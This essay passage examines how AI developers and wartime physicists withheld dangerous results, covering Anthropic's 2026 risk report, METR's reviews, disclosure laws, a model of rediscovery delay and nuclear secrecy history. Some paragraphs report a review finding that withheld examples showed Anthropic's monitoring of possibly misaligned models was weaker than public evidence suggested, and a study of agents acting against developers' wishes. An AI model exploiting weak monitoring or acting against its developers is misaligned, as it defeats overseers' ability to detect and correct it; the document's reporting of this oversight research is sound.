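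By August 2026 Anthropic was publishing far more than the companies in Bowen and colleagues' survey had, including a 186-page risk report. According to the blog commentary, Anthropic revealed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the automated filters meant to catch dangerous requests, and revised its earlier rating of chemical and biological risk as a result. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that the company also described an unreleased model that was more capable than its best public one and that its staff already used heavily.

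The report was least clear about how close Anthropic was to its threshold for automated research. In the public version, Anthropic stated that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version, which METR had read. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". From figures in the private report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration factor of 1.97. The public statement was consistent with the private estimate, but it omitted that the company was very close to the threshold and might already have crossed it.

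METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but also said it was plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, nearly three months after the risk report and five days before Anthropic told investors that the threshold was met.

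Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from METR's wider study of its research pace. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) states that Anthropic let METR share its main conclusions about risk freely but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to keep out confidential details that might help other AI companies move faster. This reason concerns rivals rather than malicious users, and it serves Anthropic's commercial interests as well as any interest in slowing the field. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and it listed the important evidence it could not discuss.

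Redactions have not always mattered this much. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of the risk that AI agents working inside the companies would act against their developers' wishes. METR stated that, except where noted in the report, no company had redacted information important to the report's conclusions. In August, METR also published an investigation of OpenAI concerning a security incident that involved the AI platform Hugging Face. Cotra writes that the investigators described their methods but did not share the instructions they had given to AI models. She thinks a careful reader could still interpret the findings about as well as she could.

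The clearest case of redaction changing a judgement comes from a different part of Anthropic's August report, on misalignment, the risk that models pursue goals their developers did not intend. Anthropic had rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that rating for METR in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, using only the internal version of the report.

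The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm, and less because of its safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, which led the reviewers to think its monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

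Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. Jurkovic and colleagues report making only minor changes after Anthropic's comments, none of which altered their conclusions. The public therefore learned that the withheld examples pointed to weaker monitoring, though not what the examples were. It would not have learned this without an outside reviewer who had seen both versions.

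### What the law requires

Four sets of rules apply to the largest developers or soon will. They differ in whether a company must assess its models, what it must tell the government and what it must publish.

| Rules | Assess | Report to government | Publish | Permitted redactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Follow the company's own published framework | Summaries of risk from internal use, every three months by default; serious incidents within 15 days | Framework; summaries of risk assessments with each new model | To protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws |
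| New York, RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much as in California | Safety incidents within 72 hours | Much as in California | Similar grounds |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Evaluate models and assess systemic risks; signatories of the Code also forecast | Unredacted frameworks and model reports, subject to national security law | Summaries, where needed to assess or reduce the risks | Details that would weaken safeguards; sensitive commercial information |
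| US federal testing framework | No public requirement | Voluntary access up to 30 days before release | No public requirement | Not public |

California's law took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above 500 million dollars whose models took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. These developers must publish and follow a framework that explains how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. The law does not set the thresholds. With each new model, developers must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and the results. These summaries could leave out the elicitation method and the threat scenario.

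A company that redacts a document under SB 53 must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as the reason for the redaction allows. It must keep the unredacted version for five years. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models, though the law exempts reasonable statements made in good faith.

The law holds a company to its own framework, which gives the company a reason to promise less there. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, repeats a complaint from the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin that Anthropic was the first company to write a separate, weaker "frontier compliance framework" alongside its own policy. Calvin says this framework contains no binding provisions on how the company uses its models internally. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the separate framework as necessary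 for flexibility.

The European rules come closest to requiring a threshold estimate. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms to public health, safety or society. Companies can show that they comply by signing the Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Signatories define tiers of risk and estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier they have already reached. They may give a range of dates or a set of probabilities, but must explain their assumptions and uncertainties.

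These forecasts go to the European Commission's AI Office as part of the framework. The public receives at most a summary, from which the company may remove sensitive details. The Code therefore lets signatories withhold much from the public, but it requires them to make the forecast.

The American federal framework is the least transparent of the four. An executive order of June 2026 called for voluntary arrangements to give the government access to leading models before release, and stated that it created no licensing requirement. Within weeks the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) describes the result as a licensing system in practice. In November The Information reported that the administration was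 refusing to release information about the framework, so outsiders cannot tell which test results or forecasts developers hand over.

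## How soon others reproduce a withheld result

A developer that redacts a result, or never works it out, withholds it only until someone else finds it. The third premise is that nobody would have supplied the missing result in wartime Germany soon enough to matter, and the fourth assumes the same about AI. Both depend on how many other people are working on the question, how fast they work, and whether they would share the answer with anyone who could use it.

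### A model of the delay

A simple model, meant only as an illustration, shows how little one group's restraint achieves in a crowded field. Suppose that n other groups are looking for a result and that each finds it at a rate of r per year. A rate of 0.5 means that a group working alone would take two years on average. If the groups work independently, their rates add up, so the average wait until one of them succeeds is 1/(nr) years. If one further group of the same ability joins the search, the wait falls to 1/((n + 1)r) years. That group's abstention therefore delays the first discovery by the difference:

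1/(nr) − 1/((n + 1)r) = 1/(n(n + 1)r) years

The table uses r = 0.5.

| Other groups (n) | Average wait if the further group takes part | Average wait if it abstains | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 year | 2 years | 1 year |
| 2 | 8 months | 1 year | 4 months |
| 4 | Just under 5 months | 6 months | About 5 weeks |
| 9 | 73 days | 81 days | 8 days |

The delay shrinks quickly because abstaining makes a difference only if the abstainer would have been first. With four other groups, the chance of that is one in five, and otherwise the abstainer gives up the result without delaying it. When the abstainer would have been first, the other groups need another six months on average, so the expected delay is a fifth of six months, or about five weeks.

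A group that does the work and keeps the result secret delays public discovery exactly as long as a group that never starts, since in both cases discovery depends on the other n groups. But the group that did the work can use the time to warn a government or prepare safeguards. In this model, the only advantage of non-computation is that the group has nothing to leak.

Restraint delays a result far longer when several groups agree to it. If four of five groups abstain, the average wait rises from just under five months to two years. The first group to abstain adds five weeks and the fourth adds a year, so each has little reason to go first. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has reprinted a statement in which leaders of AI companies describe a similar problem. They write that society may need "the option to buy time", but that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure"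 not to slow down alone.

The model's assumptions can easily be wrong. It treats all groups as equally able, but the one that abstains may be the leader. If that group works four times as fast as each of four rivals, its abstention delays the result by three months instead of five weeks. The model also assumes that r is known. If r is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9, the average delay with four other groups is about fourteen weeks, even though the average rate is still 0.5, because the slow case adds much more time than the fast case saves.

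The assumption that groups work independently is the most doubtful. A new instrument or measurement can put an answer within everyone's reach in the same month, and one group's abstention then hardly matters. But if every group wrongly believes that a question is not worth asking, an estimate based on the number of groups will predict reproduction much too soon.

### When one holder is enough

In the model, finding a result is the same as disclosing it, but several groups might find it and all keep quiet. If n groups find it and each independently publishes with probability p, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p = 0.1, this is 41 per cent for five groups and 88 per cent for twenty.

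Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, explain why p is rarely zero even among well-meaning people. In their model, each holder wants to act only if the action would benefit everyone, and each estimates the benefit with random error. It takes only one holder to act, so the most optimistic one decides the outcome. If the true harm is as large as a typical error (one standard deviation), each holder has about a 16 per cent chance of mistaking it for a benefit. With four holders, the chance that somebody acts wrongly is about one half, an effect they call the unilateralist's curse.

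In 1939 the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that a fission chain reaction could produce an explosion of unprecedented power, and decided to tell nobody. When war broke out he told fellow physicists, because he thought the Germans were probably working on a bomb. Bostrom and colleagues, who use him as an example, write that this triggered the British bomb project. That gives him too much credit, since British officials had nearly abandoned uranium until they saw the Frisch–Peierls memorandum. But his change of mind shows a weakness in the formula. The war gave every physicist who was keeping quiet the same reason to speak, so their decisions were not independent.

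A holder can also be a person within an organisation, and non-computation avoids the risk that such a person leaks the result. If 500 employees know a result, and each has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking it, the chance of a leak is about 39 per cent.

Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position should be less willing to act alone than they would be on their own judgement. They could pool their evidence, follow a vote or an existing rule, or demand a larger expected benefit before acting. In one version of their model, a lone decision-maker should act on any positive estimate of the benefit, while each of four should wait for an estimate one standard deviation above zero. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, adds that people who can act alone can avoid the curse by allowing for their own fallibility.

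History does not clearly favour this advice. In an earlier version of *The Unilateralist's Curse*, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) admitted that this advice seems to imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Church, which they called embarrassing for their argument. They suggested that people may remember the mavericks who were right better than those who were wrong. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* makes a more general case for mavericks.

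Their example of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, is closer to the situation in AI. Most people with access to the papers would presumably have voted against releasing them, while much of the public would have voted for it. A vote among the employees who know an AI company's test results would likewise exclude the people most affected.

In *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues apply the unilateralist's curse to AI developers. They argue that even if nine in ten developers are careful, the least careful tenth may be the most likely to build and release powerful models, and that open publication helps that tenth most. They add that a developer can publish a withheld result later but cannot take back a disclosure. Because researchers often publish to prove they were first, the paper recommends storing sensitive findings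 in private repositories that record the date, which would provide that proof without publication. They acknowledge that secrecy also keeps results from outside researchers who might have spotted a flaw.

### Early estimates of the critical mass

Physicists in several countries worked on the critical mass within a few years of the discovery of fission in late 1938. The table leaves out Heisenberg's own calculation of August 1945.

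| Country | People | Date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | Francis Perrin | May 1939 | A published estimate in tens of tons, for ordinary uranium |
| Britain | Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls | March 1940 | A secret estimate in kilograms, for uranium 235 |
| Soviet Union | Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton | By 1941 | An unpublished estimate in kilograms; the German invasion interrupted the work |
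| Germany | Unnamed author at Army Ordnance | February 1942 | A secret estimate of 10 to 100 kilograms |
| Japan | Yoshio Nishina's group in Tokyo | By 1943 | Kilograms, in secret discussions with the army |

Perrin was the first to publish, but his figure was for a different material and would have discouraged anyone considering a bomb. The other four groups took between fifteen months and more than four years to reach a figure in kilograms. A rate of 0.5 per year is therefore about right for the groups that reached one, but too high for physicists in general, because the table omits groups that never asked the question.

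The United States had more physicists working on uranium than most of these countries, yet its official review in 1941 still assumed a slow-neutron bomb. James Chadwick and Rotblat also worked on the problem at Liverpool but reached no conclusive result. The number of people able to do a calculation is a poor predictor of r if most of them are working on something else or have started from the wrong assumption.

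Five groups working independently, each at a rate of 0.5 results a year, would have produced the first estimate in kilograms after about five months on average, but it took fifteen. One case cannot refute a model of averages, but the estimate probably took longer because the groups shared the belief that a bomb would need tons of uranium. Once Frisch and Peierls asked about pure uranium 235, they made the estimate in a few days.

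### The Nth Country Experiment

In 1964 the American weapons laboratory now called Lawrence Livermore tested how well secrecy protects the design of a nuclear bomb. Britain and France had built their own bombs, and officials wondered how hard it would be for the next country, the "Nth", to do the same. According to a document quoted in Gizmodo's *The U.S. Government Just Declassified Cold War-Era Docs About DIY Nukes*, the laboratory wanted to see whether "a few capable physicists, unfamiliar with nuclear weapons" could produce a credible design from unclassified information.

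The laboratory hired two young physicists, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, that spring. Robert Selden later replaced Pipkorn. After about three years they had a design. According to the National Security Archive's *1960s "Nth Country Experiment" Foreshadows Today's* (2003), it would have matched the Hiroshima bomb's explosive force if someone had built it and it had worked. The experiment's conclusion was that a government with limited resources could develop a credible weapon, according to a later National Security Archive document collection.

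The government released part of the summary report in 1995, after the Archive requested it, but cut the list of unclassified publications the physicists had read. Although the publications were already public, the list was sensitive because it would have saved the next group the work of finding them. In the model, publishing a good reading list raises r for everyone else, even if it reveals no secrets.

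Three years for one small team suggests a rate of about a third per year, but the result does not transfer easily to Heisenberg's situation. The physicists at Livermore knew that a bomb could work, and their employer was paying them to design one. In 1940 nobody knew that a bomb could work, and nobody in Germany was known to be paying for a design. *Nth Country Experiment*, an encyclopedia article, also notes that basic design questions seriously delayed only the very first weapons programmes. Later countries had more trouble obtaining fissile material. A missing calculation is therefore more likely to matter when nobody has yet shown that something is possible, as with the critical mass in 1940. This is less true of AI, where developers and governments have been warning about dangerous capabilities for years.

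### The Progressive case

In 1979 the US government went to court to protect a secret that an outsider had already worked out. The Progressive, a political magazine, planned to publish an article by the journalist Howard Morland about how a hydrogen bomb works. He had pieced it together from public sources and interviews. In March the government obtained a court order blocking publication. In September a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed a letter containing similar information from Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who studied nuclear weapons as a hobby. The government then dropped the case, and the article appeared in the November issue.

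Bostrom and colleagues use the case as an example of the curse. The few governments that knew the secret had each decided to keep it. The magazine's staff thought nuclear secrecy let a small elite make policy without public scrutiny, and they judged that exposing this secrecy was worth the risk of helping other countries build hydrogen bombs. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to say whether the staff were wrong.

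The court order delayed Morland by about six months and failed as soon as Hansen appeared with the same result. Hansen was not an independent discoverer in the model's sense, because publicity about the case had prompted him to write. The government's attempt to stop Morland had increased the number of people working on the question.

### Who could have told the German army

None of this helps predict when Army Ordnance would have learned the critical mass. By 1941 physicists in Birmingham and Leningrad had a figure in kilograms, but their countries were at war with Germany or soon would be, and they kept it secret. Nishina's group in Tokyo worked for an ally, but the German army had given up the uranium project by the time the group reached a figure. The prediction depends on how many people could and would have told the German army, and there were few.

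In early 1939, physicists still published their work on fission. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, asked colleagues in the United States and France to withhold their measurements of how many neutrons fission releases, because these would show whether a chain reaction was possible. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris refused, and its publication that spring was enough by itself to defeat Szilard's plan. In late April, German physicists wrote to the War Office and the Education Ministry about the military and economic uses of uranium, and the German uranium project began the same month. Some of them would probably have written even without the Paris results, since fission had been discovered in Germany and the discovery was public.

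Secrecy improved during 1940, but too late to hide the possibility of plutonium. The Germans did not get the critical mass of uranium 235 from any foreign journal, so they would have had to get it from a spy or from one of their own physicists.

Only a few of the project's scientists were theorists who could have done the calculation properly. Those few were mostly working on reactors, which lowered r. Esau's warning not to talk too much about a bomb gave them a reason to keep an encouraging answer to themselves, which lowered p.

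Heisenberg finished his report at the end of February 1940, and Army Ordnance had its estimate of 10 to 100 kilograms in February 1942. If someone else supplied that estimate, it came two years after his report, which is the average wait in the model when one group is left and r is 0.5. If Heisenberg supplied it, no other physicist in Germany is known to have produced one. In either case, the third premise holds for 1940 and 1941, the only years in which an estimate could have made much difference.

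It holds because of circumstances that Heisenberg did not create and could not have relied on. The war had cut Germany off from foreign physicists, many of its best theorists had fled, and the army was not asking for the calculation. If he had been refusing on purpose, he could not have known whether a colleague was about to do the calculation and send it to Army Ordnance.

### Who can measure an AI model

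An AI developer that wants to withhold an estimate also has to consider whom it is withholding it from. A rival company can usually learn what it needs by testing its own models, and a malicious user can learn it once anyone publishes it. Very few people could have told the German army the critical mass, whereas thousands of people test AI models and publish what they find, often within hours of a release.

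Outsiders can measure a released model fairly well. Academic groups, government institutes and organisations such as METR can give it the same types of task that the developer used. But they usually have to test it with its safeguards on, and they may lack the developer's best elicitation methods, so a low score is weak evidence that the model lacks an ability. Outsiders can therefore reproduce a developer's finding that its model has crossed a threshold more easily than its finding that the model is safe.

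The best open-weight models are some months behind the best closed ones. Once an open-weight model matches a closed one in some dangerous ability, outsiders can establish that AI has that ability, even if the closed model's developer withheld the result. Safeguards are less of an obstacle to them with an open-weight model, because anyone who downloads it can retrain it to stop refusing. The lag therefore roughly limits how long a developer can hide that AI has the ability. It isn't an exact limit, because a particular ability may catch up sooner or later than overall test scores do, and somebody still has to run the right test.

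Outsiders cannot reproduce a result about a particular model, however skilled they are, until the company that built it releases it or lets them test it. Until then, r in the delay model is zero for them. This matters because companies use their strongest models internally before releasing them. The public knew of the unreleased model that Anthropic's staff were using in August 2026 only because Anthropic reported it.

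Even after a model is released, outsiders cannot reproduce a withheld measurement for the automated-research threshold, because measuring the pace of research inside a company requires internal data. METR could examine such data at Anthropic only with the company's permission. A rival could measure its own acceleration and guess that Anthropic's was similar, but could not check. Anyone can extrapolate public test scores to forecast when a model might cross a threshold, though with worse data than the developer has.

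Withholding lasts longest for estimates about models that a company uses internally but makes available to no one else. Outsiders need these estimates most, and if the developer does not make them, nobody else can. In this respect, AI resembles wartime Germany more than the large number of competent evaluators would suggest.

### Two refutations in October 2026

The two leading AI companies recently solved the same famous problem at almost the same time, which gives some idea of how long one of them could have kept the answer to itself. The problem concerns 3-SAT, a puzzle with a set of switches and a list of rules. Each rule names three switches and a position for each, and it is satisfied if at least one of the three is in its named position. The task is to find out whether any setting of the switches satisfies every rule. Each extra switch doubles the number of possible settings. In 1999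 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that in the worst case the time any method needs grows exponentially with the number of switches.

OpenAI announced on 26 October 2026 that one of its models had disproved the exponential time hypothesis. Anthropic published its own refutation the next day. According to Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model had found the core of Anthropic's proof on 16 October with no human input, and the two companies had worked independently. Both proofs passed a check in Lean, a program that verifies mathematics. Самойлова (2026), in *Модели OpenAI и Anthropic одновременно опровергли гипотезу экспоненциального времени*, adds that OpenAI's model was not available to the public.

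The discovery makes a good test case because publishing it was harmless. Although the result overturned a great deal of theory, nobody can use it to solve a real puzzle faster. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm does no better than trying every setting unless the input has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

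If OpenAI had withheld its proof, the delay could have been as short as a day. It might have been longer, because OpenAI's announcement may have led Anthropic to publish sooner than it had planned. But Anthropic had the algorithm ten days before the announcement, so neither company could have kept the result secret unless the other withheld it too.

If two groups worked independently, each with a rate of 0.5, the chance that the second would succeed within ten days of the first would be only about 1.4 per cent. A common cause is more likely. Both companies' models had recently become good enough and had learned from the same published mathematics, and the problem was an obvious one to try. It had gone unsolved for 27 years, so the rate for human researchers had been very low, and the rate then rose sharply for at least two companies at about the same time. This is a single case, however,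 and coincidences attract more attention than problems that only one company has solved.

OpenAI also shared the result with more people before publishing it. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes asking outside experts to act as "shepherds" for its new results. For this result, OpenAI approached the computer scientist Ryan Williams, who recruited Impagliazzo and Paturi themselves. According to *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设* (许, 2026), OpenAI did not pay them or ask them to sign a confidentiality agreement. Impagliazzo found the first version impossible to read, so the group prepared a clearer one before the release. If the result had been dangerous, the same checking would have left several more people able to disclose it.

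*The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, appeared two days after the proof was announced and linked to simpler proofs by Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali. O'Donnell and Kintali had OpenAI's paper to work from, so they were not rediscovering the result, but their speed shows that experts can make a complicated proof much easier to follow within days of its release.

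### What research agents do to the rate

AI agents that carry out research raise r for any group that can run them. Anthropic's model produced 14 million tokens (word fragments) to find its algorithm, roughly the length of a hundred long books. A large company can repeat a search of that size many times, on many questions at once. If agents raised r from 0.5 to 5 for each of four other groups, one group's abstention would delay the result by under four days instead of about five weeks.

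They do not raise r for every question. On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that solved 372 open problems. Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) points out that these were fewer than a tenth of the problems the company had given its model. The total was therefore more than 3,700. For the unsolved problems, r was still low, and nobody could have predicted which ones the model would solve. A developer deciding whether to withhold an answer likewise does not know whether its rivals' models can also solve the problem.

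At first, agents raise the rate only for the few companies with the strongest models. If a result depends on such a model, others can't reproduce it until they have one as good. How long that takes depends less on how clever they are than on how far behind their models are, which for open-weight developers is currently some months. As open-weight models improve, n can rise suddenly from two or three companies to everyone with enough computing power to run them.

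A threshold estimate is slower to reproduce than a proof. Lean can confirm that two different proofs establish the same theorem, but each company defines its own capability thresholds, and no program can confirm that a model has crossed one. Agents can still do much of the work of a capability evaluation, such as writing tasks, trying out tools and instructions, and scoring the answers. They should make it faster and cheaper for outsiders to measure released models and to find abilities that a developer's own tests missed. They make no difference for an unreleased model, because outsiders cannot test it.

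## What outsiders infer from silence

People who cannot test a model have to judge it by what its developer publishes and omits. Physicists in the early 1940s judged one another's uranium research in much the same way. When papers suddenly stopped, an expert could guess that somebody was hiding something. But when a country was restraining its research, its enemies could not see this and carried on as if it were not.

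### Szilard's campaign of 1939

Leo Szilard began worrying about nuclear chain reactions in 1933, years before anyone discovered fission. In 1935 he proposed that physicists in Britain, the United States and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with each other. The discovery of fission made the question urgent. According to Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976), a history based on private papers and interviews, Szilard took his concerns early in 1939 to Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, who replied "Nuts!"

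On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris. In his reminiscences in *The Intellectual Migration*, he recalled saying that there should be no publication if fission released neutrons, which could split further nuclei. Weart describes a more tentative letter, in which Szilard wrote that perhaps physicists should take steps to prevent publication, that nobody had reached a definite conclusion, and that he would send a cable if they agreed on anything. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot-Curie about his own fission research and did not mention secrecy.

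No cable came for weeks. Lew Kowarski, who worked with Joliot-Curie, remembered the group deciding that "probably the whole idea was abandoned. We simply published." Their paper appeared in mid-March and reported that fission releases neutrons.

The Columbia physicists had found the same thing. On 15 March German troops invaded what was left of Czechoslovakia, and a few days later Fermi reluctantly agreed to ask the Physical Review, the main American physics journal, to delay the Columbia papers. At the end of the month Szilard and the Austrian physicist Victor Weisskopf cabled a plan to Paris. Physicists would send their papers to journals to establish who had been first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts. Leading British physicists supported the plan, Bohr went along with it despite his doubts,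 and a rival American group promised to cooperate.

The French could see hardly any of this. Weart writes that, as far as they knew, the plan came from two refugees on the fringes of Columbia. The French replied that the plan was "very reasonable" but came too late, because an American news service had already reported related work in February. Szilard explained that the February work concerned a harmless side effect and that the physicists responsible had agreed to hold back further papers. Joliot-Curie decided to publish anyway.

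Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the American government's official history of the bomb project, attributes the refusal to a letter in the Physical Review submitted before all the Americans had joined the agreement. Weart found other reasons. Joliot-Curie believed in open science, and his group needed the credit to raise money for nuclear power. They thought a bomb was many years away, doubted that everyone would keep to the pact, and expected copies of the manuscripts to reach Germany and the Soviet Union anyway. Weart suggests that they might have taken the plan more seriously if Fermi, Bohr or a leading American had written to them about it.

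On 22 April the French published an estimate of how many neutrons fission releases. The estimate led George Thomson to warn the British government, and Weart says it also prompted the German physicists' letters to Berlin that month. He thinks Szilard came "within an inch of success", which is probably too generous, since Germans had discovered fission and newspapers were already discussing atomic power. But the French could not tell who else was withholding results, which made it harder for them to trust the pact.

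### Flerov and the missing American papers

American journals continued to publish on fission for another year. Szilard withheld one of his papers in February 1940 and persuaded a few colleagues to do the same. In June, two physicists at Berkeley published the article from which the Germans learned that a reactor would produce a new element. Scientists protested, including some in Britain. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, had begun asking journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them. Within weeks his committee controlled what American journals published on the subject, without government involvement. Smyth dates Breit's proposal to an April meeting, and Weart dates it to around the beginning of June.

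The censorship itself was no secret. Time reported it, and noted that the Physical Review had shrunk from two issues a month to one.

Georgy Flerov, a young Soviet physicist, had worked on fission before the war and was now serving with the air force. According to the encyclopedia entry *Flerov, Georgii Nikolaevich*, he noticed that articles on uranium, which had appeared regularly in foreign journals, had disappeared. He concluded that the work had become secret and that other countries were building an atomic bomb. He wrote to the physicist Igor Kurchatov, to the government's science chief and to Stalin. In a 1995 review of David Holloway's history of the Soviet bomb for The New York Review of Books, Peierls confirmed that Flerov had correctly inferred a secret American project from the missing papers, and dated the letter to Stalin to April 1942.

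There is little evidence that Flerov's letter started the Soviet bomb project. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov* notes that Stalin may never have seen it, and Peierls was not sure that it would have made a difference by itself. In the museum's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), Holloway attributes the decision to start the project mainly to intelligence. A spy had sent the British MAUD report to Moscow in October 1941, but the German army was approaching the city and nobody acted on it. Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, thought the material from this group of spies was too good and might be a trap. More intelligence then arrived about German work, and in September 1942 Stalin signed an order for a small project to find out whether a uranium bomb was possible.

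Flerov's evidence was harder to dismiss as a deception than the spy's. An enemy might have forged the British report to waste Soviet resources, but a whole country's physicists were unlikely to have stopped publishing just to mislead Moscow. Flerov could infer from the missing papers that a project probably existed, but not how to build a bomb. Soviet physicists got more practical help from a paper that Peierls had published before the censorship. Holloway writes that Zeldovich and Khariton based their estimate of the critical mass on it. Breit's committee therefore kept the technical content of withheld papers out of the journals, even though their absence gave away the project.

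Flerov could also easily have been wrong. Soviet nuclear research stopped in 1941 because most physicists had moved to other war work. Anyone checking Soviet journals for missing papers that winter might have suspected a bomb project that did not exist.

German physicists could see the same gap in the published papers, and Popp and colleagues think the Germans may well have suspected a secret project. But according to Gottstein, Heisenberg had concluded by 1941 that a bomb was probably beyond the means of Germany's enemies too. He would therefore have had less reason to worry about the missing papers than Flerov, who was alarmed by them because he thought other countries could build a bomb soon.

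### The withheld graphite results

One of the papers withheld in 1940 is supposed to have hurt the German project badly by not appearing. The planned reactors needed a material to slow down neutrons, and the main candidates were heavy water and graphite, a form of carbon. That spring Fermi and a student measured how well carbon would work and got an encouraging result. Szilard asked them not to publish it. Fermi lost his temper, but he kept the result secret when a senior colleague at Columbia eventually asked him to.

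German physicists then made their own measurement and got a discouraging result. They relied on heavy water instead and never had enough of it. Weart thought that publishing Fermi's figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. If he was right, this case is a much better precedent for withholding a number than Heisenberg's missing calculation, because somebody knew the result and deliberately kept it back, which sent the German project in the wrong direction.

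*Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (Park, Herzele and Koeth, 2024) re-examines the wartime reports and reaches a different conclusion. Both sides had used the same wrong value in their calculations, so neither had accurate results. Fermi's encouraging figure probably came from experimental errors. The Germans were still right that their graphite was unsuitable for a practical reactor, and they had no realistic way to make better graphite in wartime. The army's review of February 1942 recognised that the sample had been impure but judged that nobody could produce anything purer in practice. Park and colleagues therefore call the rejection of graphite a rational decision. The Americans also nearly gave up on graphite before they found a better raw material.

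Park and colleagues do not discuss American secrecy, but their findings suggest that it achieved little in this case. Heisenberg had already predicted the figure in Fermi's paper from theory in 1939, so the paper would have given the Germans a reason to doubt their own measurement, but not a new idea. Even if they had repeated it, they would still have lacked suitable graphite.

Popp and colleagues agree that heavy water was the right choice for Germany. They cite Park and colleagues for the claim that the German measurement was "absolutely correct". That overstates the finding, because the practical conclusion was sound but the measured value was wrong. They give other reasons for the choice. Germany controlled the world's only large heavy-water plant, in occupied Norway, and did not pay for what it took. The navy, which hoped to power ships with reactors, would have preferred a compact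 design.

The secrecy may have mattered more outside Germany. Weart notes that British and Soviet scientists also neglected carbon, and an argument about German supplies does not apply to them. Britain was soon America's ally, so hindering its scientists would have been a drawback of the secrecy.

### How the Allies read German journals

German physicists withheld work of military interest once the war began, but they kept publishing on many other subjects. Peierls reviewed their journals for the British during the first years of the war. He concluded that Germany had "no crash program" and that Heisenberg and a few others were probably doing some atomic research. He found this reassuring on the whole.

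Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee physicist working with Peierls, was more suspicious. Probably in late 1941, he read a new German paper on the energy needed to separate isotopes. He thought it had little practical value and saw no attempt to apply it to a large plant, but he warned that it could be a "blind", a paper published to mislead the enemy. In August 1942 he and Peierls reviewed about six months of German publications. They found a few papers relevant to the British project, mostly on minor points, and did not sound alarmed.

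In March 1944, Oppenheimer warned a Manhattan Project security officer that the Germans might be feigning ignorance. A German paper had prompted the warning. It was a secret report from January 1942 that had since been declassified and printed unchanged. At face value, the paper suggested that the Germans were far behind, but a government with a secret bomb programme would have had good reason to publish such a paper.

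This suspicion weakens the paper as evidence that Germany has no bomb programme. Suppose an intelligence officer initially thinks there is a one in two chance that Germany has one. The officer also assumes that Germany would certainly publish such a paper if it had no programme, and would publish it as cover half the time if it had one. Seeing the paper then lowers the officer's estimate of the chance of a programme only from one half to one third.

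Hundreds of papers are much stronger evidence. Germany's best-known nuclear physicists were publishing on cosmic rays and other subjects, and a bomb project would have needed at least some of them. To fake this, Germany would have had to take its best people away from the bomb. If a country with a programme would do that only one time in twenty, the officer's estimate falls to about 5 per cent. Popp and colleagues report that Soviet scientists drew this conclusion from Heisenberg's book on cosmic rays, but doubt that the Americans ever studied the German publications systematically.

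Even a thorough study would probably not have stopped the Manhattan Project. A 5 per cent chance of Hitler having a bomb was still frightening, and no prudent intelligence officer would have treated journals as proof. Officers also had little experience to draw on, since scientific intelligence was an entirely new field at the time, according to Houghton (2013) in *The Principal Uncertainty*. Popp and colleagues add that by 1944 the project had become too large and expensive to stop, and that the war with Japan continued after Germany surrendered.

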